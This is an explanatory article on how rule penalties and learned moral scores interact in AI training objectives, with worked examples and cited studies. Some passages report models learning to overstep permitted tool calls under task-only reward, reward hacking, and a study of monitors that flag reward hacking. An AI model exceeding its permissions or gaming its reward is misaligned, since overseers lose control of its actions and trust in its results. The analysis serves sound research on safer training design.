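# Scale mismatch between rule penalties and learned moral scores in blended AI objectives

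## The two terms of a blended moral objective

A blended moral objective is a training target for an AI system that combines two measures of conduct. One is a rule penalty, a fixed amount that the system loses whenever it breaks a stated rule. The other is a learned moral score, which a second model, trained on human moral judgments or preferences, gives to each response. Designers weight the two terms and add them, and the system learns to maximize the total. A larger weight on the rule penalty does not necessarily give the rule priority, because priority also depends on how the two terms behave during training.

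### Policies, rewards and advantages

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that receives a number, called the reward, which is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts it learns to heat a cold room and leave the heater off in a warm one. Its way of choosing an action in a given situation is called the policy.

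In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The model usually receives one reward for the whole response. Training repeatedly samples responses, computes their rewards, and uses them to adjust the probabilities.

The shift depends on the advantage, which is a response's reward minus the expected or observed average. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the policy produces four responses to one prompt and all four earn a reward of 7. Each advantage is zero, however high that shared reward is, so the policy doesn't change. If one response earns 9 instead, the average rises to 7.5. That response then has an advantage of 1.5 and the other three have −0.5 each, so the policy changes.

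Most training runs also subtract a third term, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Lambert treats this penalty as a guard against over-optimizing the reward, which is a separate issue from how much a rule counts relative to a score.

### How a rule penalty gets its value

The penalty is λ·v, where v is 1 if a response breaks the rule and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the penalty for a violation. Most of the work in calculating the penalty is computing v.

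The cleanest way to set v is with a program. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small language model on tasks where it could get more done by calling an external service more often than its instructions allowed. A program checked the record of each attempt and set v to 1 if the model had overstepped at any point, and λ was 1. Under restricted permission, the model broke a requirement in 27.1% of attempts before training. Training on a reward for completed work alone raised that rate to 75.0%, while training with the penalty included lowered it to 8.3%. The model trained with the penalty also got less done under the restriction than the one trained without it (0.689 against 0.908 on a measure of verified work), as one would expect when some of the extra output came from forbidden calls. The experiment is good evidence that a flat penalty can change behavior, but it doesn't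 test such a penalty against a moral scorer because the other term was a task reward.

Designers differ on whether repeated breaches increase the penalty. Shen's penalty is the same for one breach as for ten. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) subtracts 0.4 for each faulty call to a tool that retrieves safety rules. One baseline in *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on safety training for tool-using agents, multiplies instead of subtracting. It runs yes/no checks, such as whether every tool the agent used was on a safe list, and a failed check reduces the whole reward to zero.

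Many rules, such as a ban on cruel sentences, can't be checked by a simple program. The usual substitute is a classifier that returns a number for how likely or how serious a violation is, and v is 1 when that number passes a threshold.

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tested agents in 25 text-based adventure games. They trained a language model on everyday moral judgments and used it to score the immorality of each candidate action. If the score crossed a threshold, they subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of that action's value, which in practice banned it. The agents' harm per episode, weighted by severity, fell from 3.13 to 1.90, while their progress through the games hardly changed (3.68% against 3.64%).

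Hendrycks and colleagues then removed the threshold and subtracted the raw probability, multiplied by 10, from the reward. Harm was 2.42 and progress was 3.08%, both worse than with the threshold. They attributed this to noise in the classifier. Subtracting a constant 0.5 from the reward for each flagged action, their closest variant to λ·v, gave a harm score of 2.15. When perfect labels from the games' annotated source code replaced the classifier, the ban on flagged actions cut harm to 0.13. Most of the 1.90 harm that remained under the ban with the classifier therefore came from the classifier's mistakes.

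A rule penalty can contain a neural network. It still counts as a rule penalty because the designer sets the size of the penalty in advance and each response receives either all of it or none.

### How a scorer learns a moral score

The learned moral score, s, is a single number returned by a scorer, a model that reads a prompt and a response. Its size is not preset. According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), the standard training data for such models is pairwise comparisons, in which annotators choose which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer.

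The Bradley-Terry model turns those choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scorer to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log sigmoid(s_chosen − s_rejected) over all the recorded pairs. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores. The size of the gaps depends on the data and the training.

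Annotators can also give ratings, which the scorer then learns to predict. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) sketch instructions for rating a chatbot's responses from 1 to 7 when it should refuse a request. A short apology with a plain refusal gets a 7, each fault, such as a judgmental tone, lowers the rating by a point, and a response with disallowed content gets a 1.

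A third option is an absolute label, acceptable or unacceptable. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that labels suit safety better than comparisons do, because a pairwise scorer has to rate one of two harmless responses as worse. Adding labels to the comparisons may not fix this, because k responses yield k labels but k(k−1)/2 pairs, or ten pairs for five responses. They compared their label-trained scorer with one from an earlier method that was trained on both labels and comparisons. The test case was a harmless reply advising a novelist who had asked about picking a lock to call a locksmith. The earlier scorer rated the reply 0.80 for harm, and theirs rated it 0.05. They attribute the earlier scorer's rating to its sensitivity to alarming keywords as well as its pairwise training, so the example does not isolate the effect of either.

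Training can also use human moral labels more directly. *MoralReason* (2025) starts from 680 deliberately ambiguous moral scenarios with human annotations, adds reasoning in utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical styles, and rewards a model for both its decision and its reasoning.

### Why designers add the two

The blended objective puts both terms into one formula:

U = w·s − λ·v

Here w is the weight on the learned score, and U is the reward that the policy learns to maximize.

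The case for blending is that the two terms fail in different ways. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, place methods on a continuum from fully hand-written to fully learned. Hand-written rules are easy to read and easy for a regulator to check, but they are brittle, since nobody can define "harm" for every situation and rules can conflict. The paper cites an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot, caught between two of its laws, does nothing and leaves its human colleagues in danger. Learned morality adapts better and picks up preferences that people hold but can't state. But it has no guarantees, and a policy may find responses that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* makes much the same case for combining them, on the grounds that pre-defined moral rewards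 are transparent but inflexible, while preference data leaves the values implicit.

There is also a practical argument for blending. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI found that some annotators comparing responses about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. A scorer trained on those comparisons could learn this mistake, and correcting it might require new data. They therefore kept a learned reward model for helpfulness and added a weighted sum of rule features. Most of these features are a language model's probabilities that a statement such as "the response is judgmental" is true. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the blend scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline that relied on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained on helpfulness alone. They fitted the feature weights to ranked examples so that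 the total reward would order responses correctly, a step that a designer skips by simply picking λ.

In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) used a language model to extract rules from preference data, then added the share of rules that each response satisfied to a learned reward. Their model's length-corrected win rate on a standard chat benchmark was 28.6% higher in relative terms than with the learned reward alone, and they saw less reward hacking.

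Neither system quite fits w·s − λ·v with a moral scorer, because the learned term measures helpfulness in Mu's system and general preference in AutoRule. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) does use a moral rule, under which an agent loses 3 points for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, but the other term is a game payoff between 0 and 4. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, and the last one hints at the problem of scale. A penalty of 3 is large in a game worth at most 4 points a round but would be trivial in one worth 400.

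### An example: the kept confidence

Suppose someone has told an assistant something in confidence, and a worried friend now asks about it. The assistant has a rule to keep confidences. Response A follows the rule, while response B gently reveals the secret in a way that human judges found kinder. The scorer, trained on such judgments, gives B the higher score. Let w = 1 and λ = 5.

| Response | Learned score s | Violation v | U = s − 5v |
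|---|---|---|---|
| A, keeps the confidence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, reveals it kindly | 4 | 1 | −1 |

B's learned score is 3 higher than A's, so under the Bradley-Terry formula judges would choose B about 95% of the time. The penalty of 5 on B is larger than that gap, so A gets the higher total reward. If the policy samples each response once, the average reward is 0, A has an advantage of 1 and B of −1, and training makes the assistant more discreet. Without the penalty, B would have an advantage of 1.5 and A of −1.5, and training would make the assistant less discreet.

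The designer who chose λ = 5 got the intended result, but three things can overturn it while λ stays at 5. The first is units. The penalty is worth five points of learned score, but the formula doesn't define how much moral difference a point represents. The second is variance. The policy learns from differences among the responses it samples, so if they all keep a rule or all break it, the penalty for that rule has no effect on learning, whatever the size of λ. The third is drift. Developers retrain scorers, and if the next one gives B a 7 and leaves A at 1, B's total rises to 2, above A's 1, and the assistant learns to tell.

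## Units: how large a score gap pays for one violation

In the example of the kept confidence, the rule held because the penalty was larger than the gap in learned score. The same comparison settles every choice between a response that keeps a rule and one that breaks it. If A keeps the rule and B breaks it, B earns the higher total when

w·s_B − λ > w·s_A

or, after rearranging, when

s_B − s_A > λ/w

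The break-even gap, λ/w, is the difference in learned score that exactly offsets one violation. With w = 1 and λ = 5, the gap is 5 points, so B's lead of 3 isn't enough. Raising w to 2 cuts the gap to 2.5 points, so B wins.

If every learned score doubles while w stays at 1 and λ at 5, A scores 2 and B scores 8. The scorer still ranks all responses in the same order, but B's lead is now 6, which exceeds the penalty of 5. B's total is 3 and A's is 2, so the assistant learns to reveal the secret. A designer who knows only that λ is 5 can't tell whether training will produce an assistant that keeps the secret or one that reveals it.

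### Break-even gaps in trained agents

A penalty's unit is easiest to see when the other term in the objective is a game score. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. They estimated that one more killing was worth about 2.5 points of game reward. Their standard penalty was 10 points per killing, and they also tried a penalty of 1.

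| Penalty per killing | Episodes with at least one killing | Average game reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 37.1 |
| 1 | 76% | 35.3 |
| 10 | 1% | 31.8 |

The agents mostly went on killing under a penalty of 1, which is less than a killing is worth, and almost stopped under a penalty of 10, which is four times what a killing is worth. Under the smaller penalty, only about 14% of episodes had more than one killing, which fits Singh and colleagues' observation that the temptation was concentrated in the first. The first killing was often worth more than 1 point and the next one usually less. The break-even gap is constant, but the gain from breaking a rule varies between occasions and between rules. In a second scenario, where the violation was cutting too much wood, each extra violation was worth only about 1.1 points, so a penalty of 10 was about nine times the gain.

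*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) used a formula very close to the blended objective to train a therapy chatbot on simulated patients. A language model rates each conversation from 0 to 6 on nine therapeutic skills and checks it for four kinds of unsafe conduct, such as failing to respond when a patient is in imminent danger. The formula divides each rating by 6, gives it a weight of 1, and subtracts 0.1 for each kind of unsafe conduct. One rating point is therefore worth about 0.17, so a gain of 0.6 of a point on a single skill offsets one violation. A chatbot that ignored a crisis could still raise its total score if its rating for setting an agenda improved by more than that.

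The model didn't learn to trade violations for a higher score. Human raters found that violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20 after training, while average skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. A likely reason is that ignoring a crisis seldom improves a therapist's ratings. A low break-even gap does damage only where breaking the rule raises the score, and a good average doesn't rule out such cases.

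### What one point of learned score measures

When a scorer is trained on comparisons, its scores get their meaning from how often judges prefer one response to another, not from game points. The Bradley-Terry formula leaves an additive constant undetermined, and because annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, that constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect the choice between A and B, since the constant cancels in s_B − s_A.

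The size of the gap is less arbitrary because one point is one logit, the unit of log-odds. Each extra point multiplies the odds that a judge prefers B by e, or about 2.7. When w = 1 and the scorer fits its data well, a designer can convert the penalty into the share of judges who would prefer B at a gap of that size.

| Break-even gap | Share of judges who must prefer the violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
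| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

Setting λ = 5 therefore means breaking the rule only when more than 99.3% of judges would favor doing so. Few designers would describe their choice of λ this way, but it is the closest available interpretation of the number.

Even this meaning rests on a convention. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the assumption behind it. Each annotator judges a response by its true value plus a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose fixed width sets the unit of the score. They also give the model that results from a standard normal distribution, which has a similar shape. If 95% of annotators prefer B, the score gap is 2.94 under the logistic version and 1.64 under the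 normal one. If B breaks a rule and the penalty is 2, training on the same data would favor breaking the rule under the logistic version but keeping it under the normal one.

A more serious problem for moral scores is that the gap measures agreement among judges and is a poor measure of importance. If 99% of judges prefer the more courteous of two refusals, the gap is 4.6. If 60% would break a promise to spare someone great distress and 40% would keep it, the gap is 0.4, though much more is at stake. With a penalty of 3 per violation, the blended objective would favor breaking a rule for the sake of courtesy but not to spare someone great distress. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the designer wanted from the score, but a scorer trained only on which response people chose has no direct way to learn how much they cared.

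### When the data set no size at all

The link between score gaps and agreement also depends on judges sometimes disagreeing. If 73% of comparisons favor B, a gap of 1 fits best, because a larger gap would make the other 27% too unlikely. But Sun and colleagues point out that in typical preference data each response appears in only one comparison. A flexible scorer may then be able to rank every chosen response above its rejected partner, in which case statisticians call the data separable.

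On separable data, larger gaps always fit better. The Bradley-Terry training loss for one pair is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. It approaches zero but never gets there, so doubling every score always improves the fit a little. What stops the growth is regularization, meaning any device that discourages extreme outputs, or simply the end of training. Lambert notes that developers most often train scorers for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. A second pass might leave the ranking almost unchanged and still widen the gaps, and the rule would then be cheaper to break. (More consistent labels can do the same when developers retrain a scorer.)

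Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order, because any transformation that keeps the order also keeps the best response on top. They are right when a designer picks the best response by learned score alone. Once the designer subtracts a fixed λ from the scores of some responses, the order of the totals also depends on the size of the gaps between the learned scores.

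### Logits and probabilities

Passing each score through the sigmoid function keeps s between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1. If λ/w is also at least 1, no score gap can more than offset a violation. If the scorer returns logits instead, the gaps have no upper limit.

The drawback is that probabilities saturate. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.91 as the logit goes from 0 to 2.3, but only from 0.99 to 0.999 as it goes from 4.6 to 6.9, an equal distance. Two responses with very high logits, or two with very low ones, therefore get almost the same probability, and even a small λ outweighs any difference between them.

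Squashing scores into probabilities also makes the gap depend on the additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined. In the kept-confidence example, the scores 1 and 4 become 0.73 and 0.98, a gap of 0.25. An equally well-fitted scorer could return −2 and 1, which become 0.12 and 0.73, a gap of 0.61. With w = 1 and λ = 0.5, the assistant keeps the secret under the first scorer and reveals it under the second, although both predict identical preferences. Probabilities are safer when the scorer learned from absolute labels, as Pandit and colleagues' harm classifier did, because the labels fix the middle of the scale.

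### When an added constant matters

When a chatbot receives one unsquashed score per response, adding a constant to every score raises the average by the same amount, so the constant cancels out of the advantage. This cancellation fails in two common designs.

Safe RLHF's earlier harm scorer, which Pandit and colleagues criticize, treats any score above zero as unsafe, and its training on comparisons can push a harmless response over that threshold. Pandit and colleagues used both this scorer and their own to rate 1,000 responses from their chatbot. Safe RLHF's scorer marked only 230 as safe, and human experts agreed with 217 of those. The new scorer marked 898 as safe, and the experts agreed with 842. So the older scorer was nearly always right when it marked a response as safe, but it missed hundreds of other safe responses. A scorer that ordered responses sensibly but had its zero in the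 wrong place would produce this pattern, though the older scorer's sensitivity to alarming words could also explain it.

When an agent receives a score at every step and episodes vary in length, adding 1 to every step's score raises the total by 10 in a ten-step episode but by only 4 in a four-step one. The difference of 6 exceeds a penalty of 5, so an agent could gain by breaking a rule just to prolong the episode. If the agent is instead stopped at its first violation, one of the methods Singh and colleagues tested, it incurs the penalty and also loses whatever reward was still to come. Stopping therefore adds to the penalty if the remaining steps would have earned positive scores, but gives the agent a reason to break the rule if they would have earned negative ones.

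### Jiminy Cricket and the penalty of 10

The text-adventure experiments that Hendrycks and colleagues ran in 2021 include a penalty that looks absolute but isn't. The games, called Jiminy Cricket, have over 400,000 lines of source code, which annotators read through to mark every morally significant event. Each method played every game from five starting points, for a total of 125 runs.

At each turn, a small language model proposes commands and a second network gives each command a Q-value, its estimate of the future game reward if the agent takes that command. The moral classifier, a language model called RoBERTa-large, reads each command as a sentence beginning with "I". Its verdict enters the Q-values through the rule

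Q′ = Q − γ·1[immoral score > τ]

where the bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, and γ = 10. Here γ does the work of λ, and Q takes the place of the learned score.

The agent samples a command by the softmax rule, which makes each command's probability proportional to e raised to its Q′. Subtracting 10 therefore divides the odds of a flagged command by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If a flagged and an unflagged command start with equal Q-values, the agent will almost never choose the flagged one. But the penalty works as a ban only while the gaps between Q-values stay well below 10. If the flagged command leads by 5, the odds against it are still about 150 to 1. At a lead of 10 the two are equally likely, and at a lead of 12 the agent prefers the flagged command by about 7 to 1.

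In these games, the gaps between Q-values were apparently small enough for a penalty of 10 to work as a ban. With perfect labels, it removed nearly all harm. The researchers attribute the remainder to situations the agent could not avoid. The softmax rule explains how these arise, because if every proposed command is immoral, all of them lose 10 and their probabilities don't change. But these agents were also poor players, finishing under 4% of the games on average. A stronger agent that had learned to expect large rewards could have much wider gaps between its Q-values, and a penalty of 10 might then make immoral commands less likely without ruling them out.

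Hendrycks and colleagues compared the ban with a penalty of 0.5 on the reward itself. The harm scores were as follows.

| Source of moral labels | Subtract 10 from the Q-value | Subtract 0.5 from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| Learned classifier | 1.90 | 2.15 |

Without either penalty, harm was 3.13. The paper concludes that changing the Q-values works better than changing the reward. The results favor that method, but it used a penalty of 10, while the reward penalty was only 0.5, which a single game point, counted at face value, more than offsets. A reward penalty of 10 would have made a fairer comparison. With the learned classifier, the difference between the methods is small, since neither can deter an immoral act that the classifier misses.

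The text of the paper gives the improvement from 3.13 to 1.90 as 64%, but the reduction in its table is 39%. The larger figure probably comes from dividing the difference by 1.90 instead of 3.13, which gives about 65%.

Units also help to explain why the raw probability did worse than the thresholded one on both harm and progress. With the threshold at 0.39, a command scored at 0.3 loses nothing and a command scored at 0.4 loses 10. When the researchers subtracted 10 times the raw score instead, the first lost 3 and the second lost 4. The raw score therefore penalized harmless commands that the threshold would have spared, and penalized suspect ones less than the threshold would have.

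### Matching thresholds across scorers

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.39 to set the rate of false alarms, not as a moral judgment. They generated 100 commands at each step of expert walkthroughs, used the annotations to sort them into immoral and acceptable, and picked the cut-off at which the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the acceptable ones. The same method gave a threshold of −1.92 for a second scorer, which estimates how pleasant a situation is and flags a command whose score falls below the cut-off. The two thresholds are otherwise unrelated, but the scorers are comparable because they have the same false-alarm rate.

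Two scorers with equal false-alarm rates can still catch different violations, so equal rates don't make them equally good. With the pleasantness scorer, harm was 2.44 and progress was 3.96%, compared with 1.90 and 3.64% with the moral classifier. But the pleasantness scorer did better on the gravest acts, such as killing a person, where harm was 0.040 compared with 0.054.

Developers still match thresholds this way. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes training in which a monitor scores each token (a fragment of text) that a model writes, and each flagged token gets a reward of −4. The main monitor returns values between 0 and 1. Its cut-off is 0.5 for flagging a token and 0.7 for the test that can make a whole response lose its bonus. A simpler monitor needed cut-offs of 12.38 and 14.75 to flag tokens at the same rates on a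 validation set. A third monitor, with cut-offs of 268.5 and 286.5, also flagged ordinary text, and the researchers stopped that run at step 90 after the reward had fallen to zero. All three runs used the same penalty for a flagged token, so the size of the penalty alone is a poor guide to how harsh the training will be.

### How large a penalty needs to be

Later work on text games has used smaller penalties. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on ten games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a larger collection with labels for deception, killing, power-seeking and other conduct. One agent follows the Jiminy Cricket rule with three scorers, which have penalties of 1, 1 and 2 and thresholds of −3, −3 and −8. Under softmax choice, a penalty of 1 reduces the odds of a flagged action to about 37% of their previous value. Violations still fell from 162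 to 106, on a scale where a random agent scores 100, while game points fell only from 29.7 to 27.7.

Their own method avoids subtracting one unit from another. They turn both the Q-values and the output of a moral classifier into probabilities over the available actions, and mix them:

π(a) = (1 − α)·P_game(a) + α·P_moral(a)

A mixing weight α has a clearer meaning than a penalty of 10, but it can't ban an action unless it equals 1. At α = 0.5, an action that the game-playing agent is certain to take keeps a probability of at least one half, however badly the classifier rates it. At that setting, points fell to 15.6 and total violations to 100. At α = 1, points were 11.9, about what random play earns, and violations were 95. These totals understate what the method can do, because each agent was steered away from only one kind of violation. Agents steered away from killing at α = 1 scored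 50 on killing, against 102 for the agent with the fixed penalties. Still, α = 0.5 reduced total violations only slightly compared with the fixed penalties, and it lost nearly half the game points.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, a 2022 paper, includes the result that if an agent can behave ethically at all, some finite weight on the ethical term makes every optimal policy ethical. Intuitively, a finite problem has a largest gain per violation, so any penalty above that gain is enough. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, a 2025 paper on groups of interacting agents, gives a formula for the smallest sufficient penalty, which rises linearly with the largest gain from misconduct.

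Both results need a known scale, and so does a guarantee from Pandit and colleagues, who penalize a chatbot when its average harm score exceeds a limit. If rewards never exceed R_max in absolute value, a penalty weight λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the overshoot within ε. For rewards between −10 and 10 and a tolerated overshoot of 0.05, λ would have to be at least 200. If the rewards were doubled, it would have to be at least 400. A scorer trained on comparisons has no stated maximum, and in practice Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate fixed λ by experiment, without using R_max. Their chatbot's good results are therefore evidence only for that λ with that reward model.

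Making λ very large creates a different problem. *RLNVR* (2025), which deals with training language models on unverified real-world rewards, combined several penalties of 0.1 to 0.3 for faults such as repetition. Typical positive rewards were between 0.1 and 0.8. When the penalties added up, they outweighed the rewards, and the model learned to echo its prompt because anything more creative risked a penalty. *RLNVR* cut the penalties by 60 to 75% and suggests keeping their combined maximum below half of a typical reward. That limit may suit faults of style, but it would be bad advice for a rule against betraying confidences, because an ordinary good score would then outweigh the penalty for the betrayal.

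In the extreme case, only the penalty is left. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalizing agents for how they carry out a task, reports that with no reward, task success fell to zero in every run. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules of this kind, so a designer who raises λ to be safe needs to check that the agent still has a reason to act.

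## Variance: which term supplies the training signal

The break-even gap determines which policy would earn the most reward, but what the policy learns from its next batch of responses depends on how much each term varies across that batch. So a designer can pick a sensible λ and still get a run in which the penalty has almost no influence for long stretches, or so much that the moral score has little.

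### A term's share of the signal

One way to measure a term's influence is its share of the signal:

share = Cov(term, total) / Var(total)

The total is U = w·s − λ·v, with terms w·s and −λ·v. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The two terms' shares of the variance of U always add up to 1.

Suppose one training step multiplies the probability of each response by 1 + η·A, where A is the response's advantage and η is a small step size. The average total reward U then rises by η·Var(U), and the average of any other quantity X changes by η·Cov(X, U). A term's share is the fraction of the rise in U that it contributes. Real updates to a language model only approximate this, because they can't adjust each response's probability separately.

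Suppose λ = 5, w = 1, and the learned score has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with violations. If a fraction p of responses break the rule, the penalty's variance is 25p(1 − p).

| Violation rate | Variance of the penalty | Penalty's share of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25 | 86% |
| 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 4.2% | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.025 | 2% |

As the policy learns the rule, the penalty goes from supplying most of the training signal to very little, even though the objective stays the same. A policy that breaks the rule 99% of the time also gets only 20% of its signal from the penalty, because it rarely samples a response that keeps the rule.

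In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive a closely related measure, the correlation between each reward and the advantage. When the terms are uncorrelated, each term's share of the variance is the square of that correlation. They also show that a large share can be useless. In one experiment, an agent chose among 50 options, and each of three rewards was an option's value plus random noise whose standard deviation was 10, 1 or 0.1. The noisiest reward supplied nearly all the variance, and agents trained on the sum learned the other two slowly or not at all.

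The same group trained language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Each reward looked reasonable alone, but readability varied more in the reported training curves and dominated training. With a Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped using Japanese characters and returned simple English sentences. A judge model preferred its output to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons.

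### When violations become rare

Suppose the policy samples eight responses per prompt and breaks the rule 1% of the time. About 92% of the groups contain no violation (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92), and the penalty contributes nothing to what the policy learns from them. Nearly all the other groups contain a single violation, and in those the penalty supplies about 73% of the reward variance. The 20% in the table pools both kinds of group.

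Much of this is harmless. The penalty rarely applies because the policy is following the rule, and the remaining violations keep falling at a steady relative rate. Each step changes the violation rate by −η·λ·p(1 − p). With η = 0.01, a rate of 20% falls to 19.2% and a rate of 1% falls to 0.95%, so a step removes 4% of the violations in the first case and 5% in the second. The process also tends to correct itself, because the penalty's share rises again if pursuing a higher score makes violations more common.

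A rule penalty that rarely affects training does more harm when violations are severe. At a rate of 1%, a million conversations about secrets would include 10,000 betrayed confidences. A violation that occurs once in 10,000 responses appears in only about one in 1,250 groups of eight responses, so a short training run may hardly ever sample it. In all the other groups, the learned score shapes the policy, however large the penalty weight λ is.

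### When the score and the penalty overlap

So far the learned score has been unrelated to the rule. This is unlikely for a moral scorer, because judges who value discretion will already have marked down responses that betray a confidence. The next table varies the average learned score of rule-breaking responses minus that of rule-keeping responses. Throughout, 20% of responses break the rule, λ is 5, and the learned score has a variance of 1 within each group.

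| Average score lead of rule-breaking responses | Net loss per violation | Penalty's share | Score's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | 71% | 29% |
| 0 | 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | −1 | −69% | 169% |

With a lead of −1, the objective counts each violation twice, once through λ and once through the score, so an intended deduction of 5 points becomes 6. With a lead of 3, a violation lowers the objective by only 2 points, yet the penalty supplies nearly all of the training signal. This happens because reducing violations also lowers the score, which almost cancels the score's gains elsewhere. A high share for the penalty therefore doesn't prove that enforcement is strong.

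With a lead of 6, the penalty's share is negative, meaning violations increase while the total reward improves. The share turns negative, and learning starts to favor breaking the rule, when the average lead passes the break-even gap, which is 5 points here and λ/w in general.

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues measured how much double counting can matter in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026). They trained a small language model to call software tools, with rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure. The last three were zero whenever accuracy wasn't positive, so the rewards rose and fell together. They estimated that even when all the rewards have the same spread, the covariances between them account for 34% of the variance of the weighted sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

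Whether to correct for this double counting depends, as they point out, on what the weights are supposed to mean. The designer intends it if λ is a penalty on top of whatever human judges think of a violation, but not if λ is supposed to be the whole penalty. Their correction, whitening, transforms the rewards into uncorrelated components before adding them, and it can overshoot. With two rewards weighted a and b, the one with the smaller weight starts to count negatively once their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, that threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment where the correlation reached about 0.98, the format reward, which had the smaller weight, fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

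With a moral objective, whitening could likewise train the assistant to break a rule if the rule penalty had the smaller weight and the scorer already tracked the rule closely. The benefits were modest. With three or four rewards, the full method raised the average training reward by almost 4% over one that normalizes each reward separately, but accuracy on new examples was slightly lower. The full method also normalized rewards across the whole batch of responses instead of prompt by prompt, and the researchers didn't test how much of the gain came from whitening.

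### One denominator for the whole sum

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several responses to a prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. When each response has several rewards, the usual approach, according to *GDPO* (2026), is to add them and normalize the sum this way.

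All the terms then share one denominator. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) note that the square of this denominator is the sum of every variance and covariance among the rewards, so the reward with the largest variance can dominate it. In their example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of that sum, even though the other two have a correlation of 0.98.

Dividing by a single number changes how strongly each difference between responses moves the policy, but it doesn't change the order of the responses in a group or the break-even gap. In an example group of eight, one response breaks the rule. Its learned score is average, and the group's learned scores have a standard deviation of 1.

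| λ | Standard deviation of the total | Advantage of the rule-breaking response | Advantage gained per extra point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | −0.83 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.93 | −2.26 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 16.6 | −2.64 | 0.06 |

Raising λ from 5 to 50 strengthens the push against the violation by only 17% but cuts the effect of the moral score by 88%. In a group of eight with one violator, the violator's advantage cannot fall below −√7 (about −2.65), however large λ is. Under summed GRPO, a very large penalty therefore mostly weakens the effect of the moral score in groups that contain a violation. A response that keeps the rule can also get a negative advantage. With λ = 5, one that scores one point below average gets −0.19. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that correct answers can receive negative advantages in this way when other rewards are added to correctness.

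In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on two terms much like those of a blended moral objective: a Bradley-Terry score learned from human preferences and a checklist of yes/no questions about whether the picture matched the request. Training on one such learned score alone raised it by 33% but lowered the checklist result by about 14%. They report that when the terms are combined in a weighted sum and share a denominator, the term with the highest variance dominates the group's spread, which makes the weights extremely hard to tune. They therefore normalized each term separately. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes the same mismatch between pass/fail checks and a reward model's logits.

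A different problem arises when the terms cancel. Suppose two responses keep a rule and have learned scores of 1.0 and 1.1, while two others break it and have scores of 6.0 and 6.1. With λ = 5, the totals are 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.1. Their standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1. A difference of 0.1 in the learned score, which could easily be noise in the scorer, moves the policy as much as a difference of 10 would. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) give this amplified noise as one of their reasons for avoiding summed GRPO.

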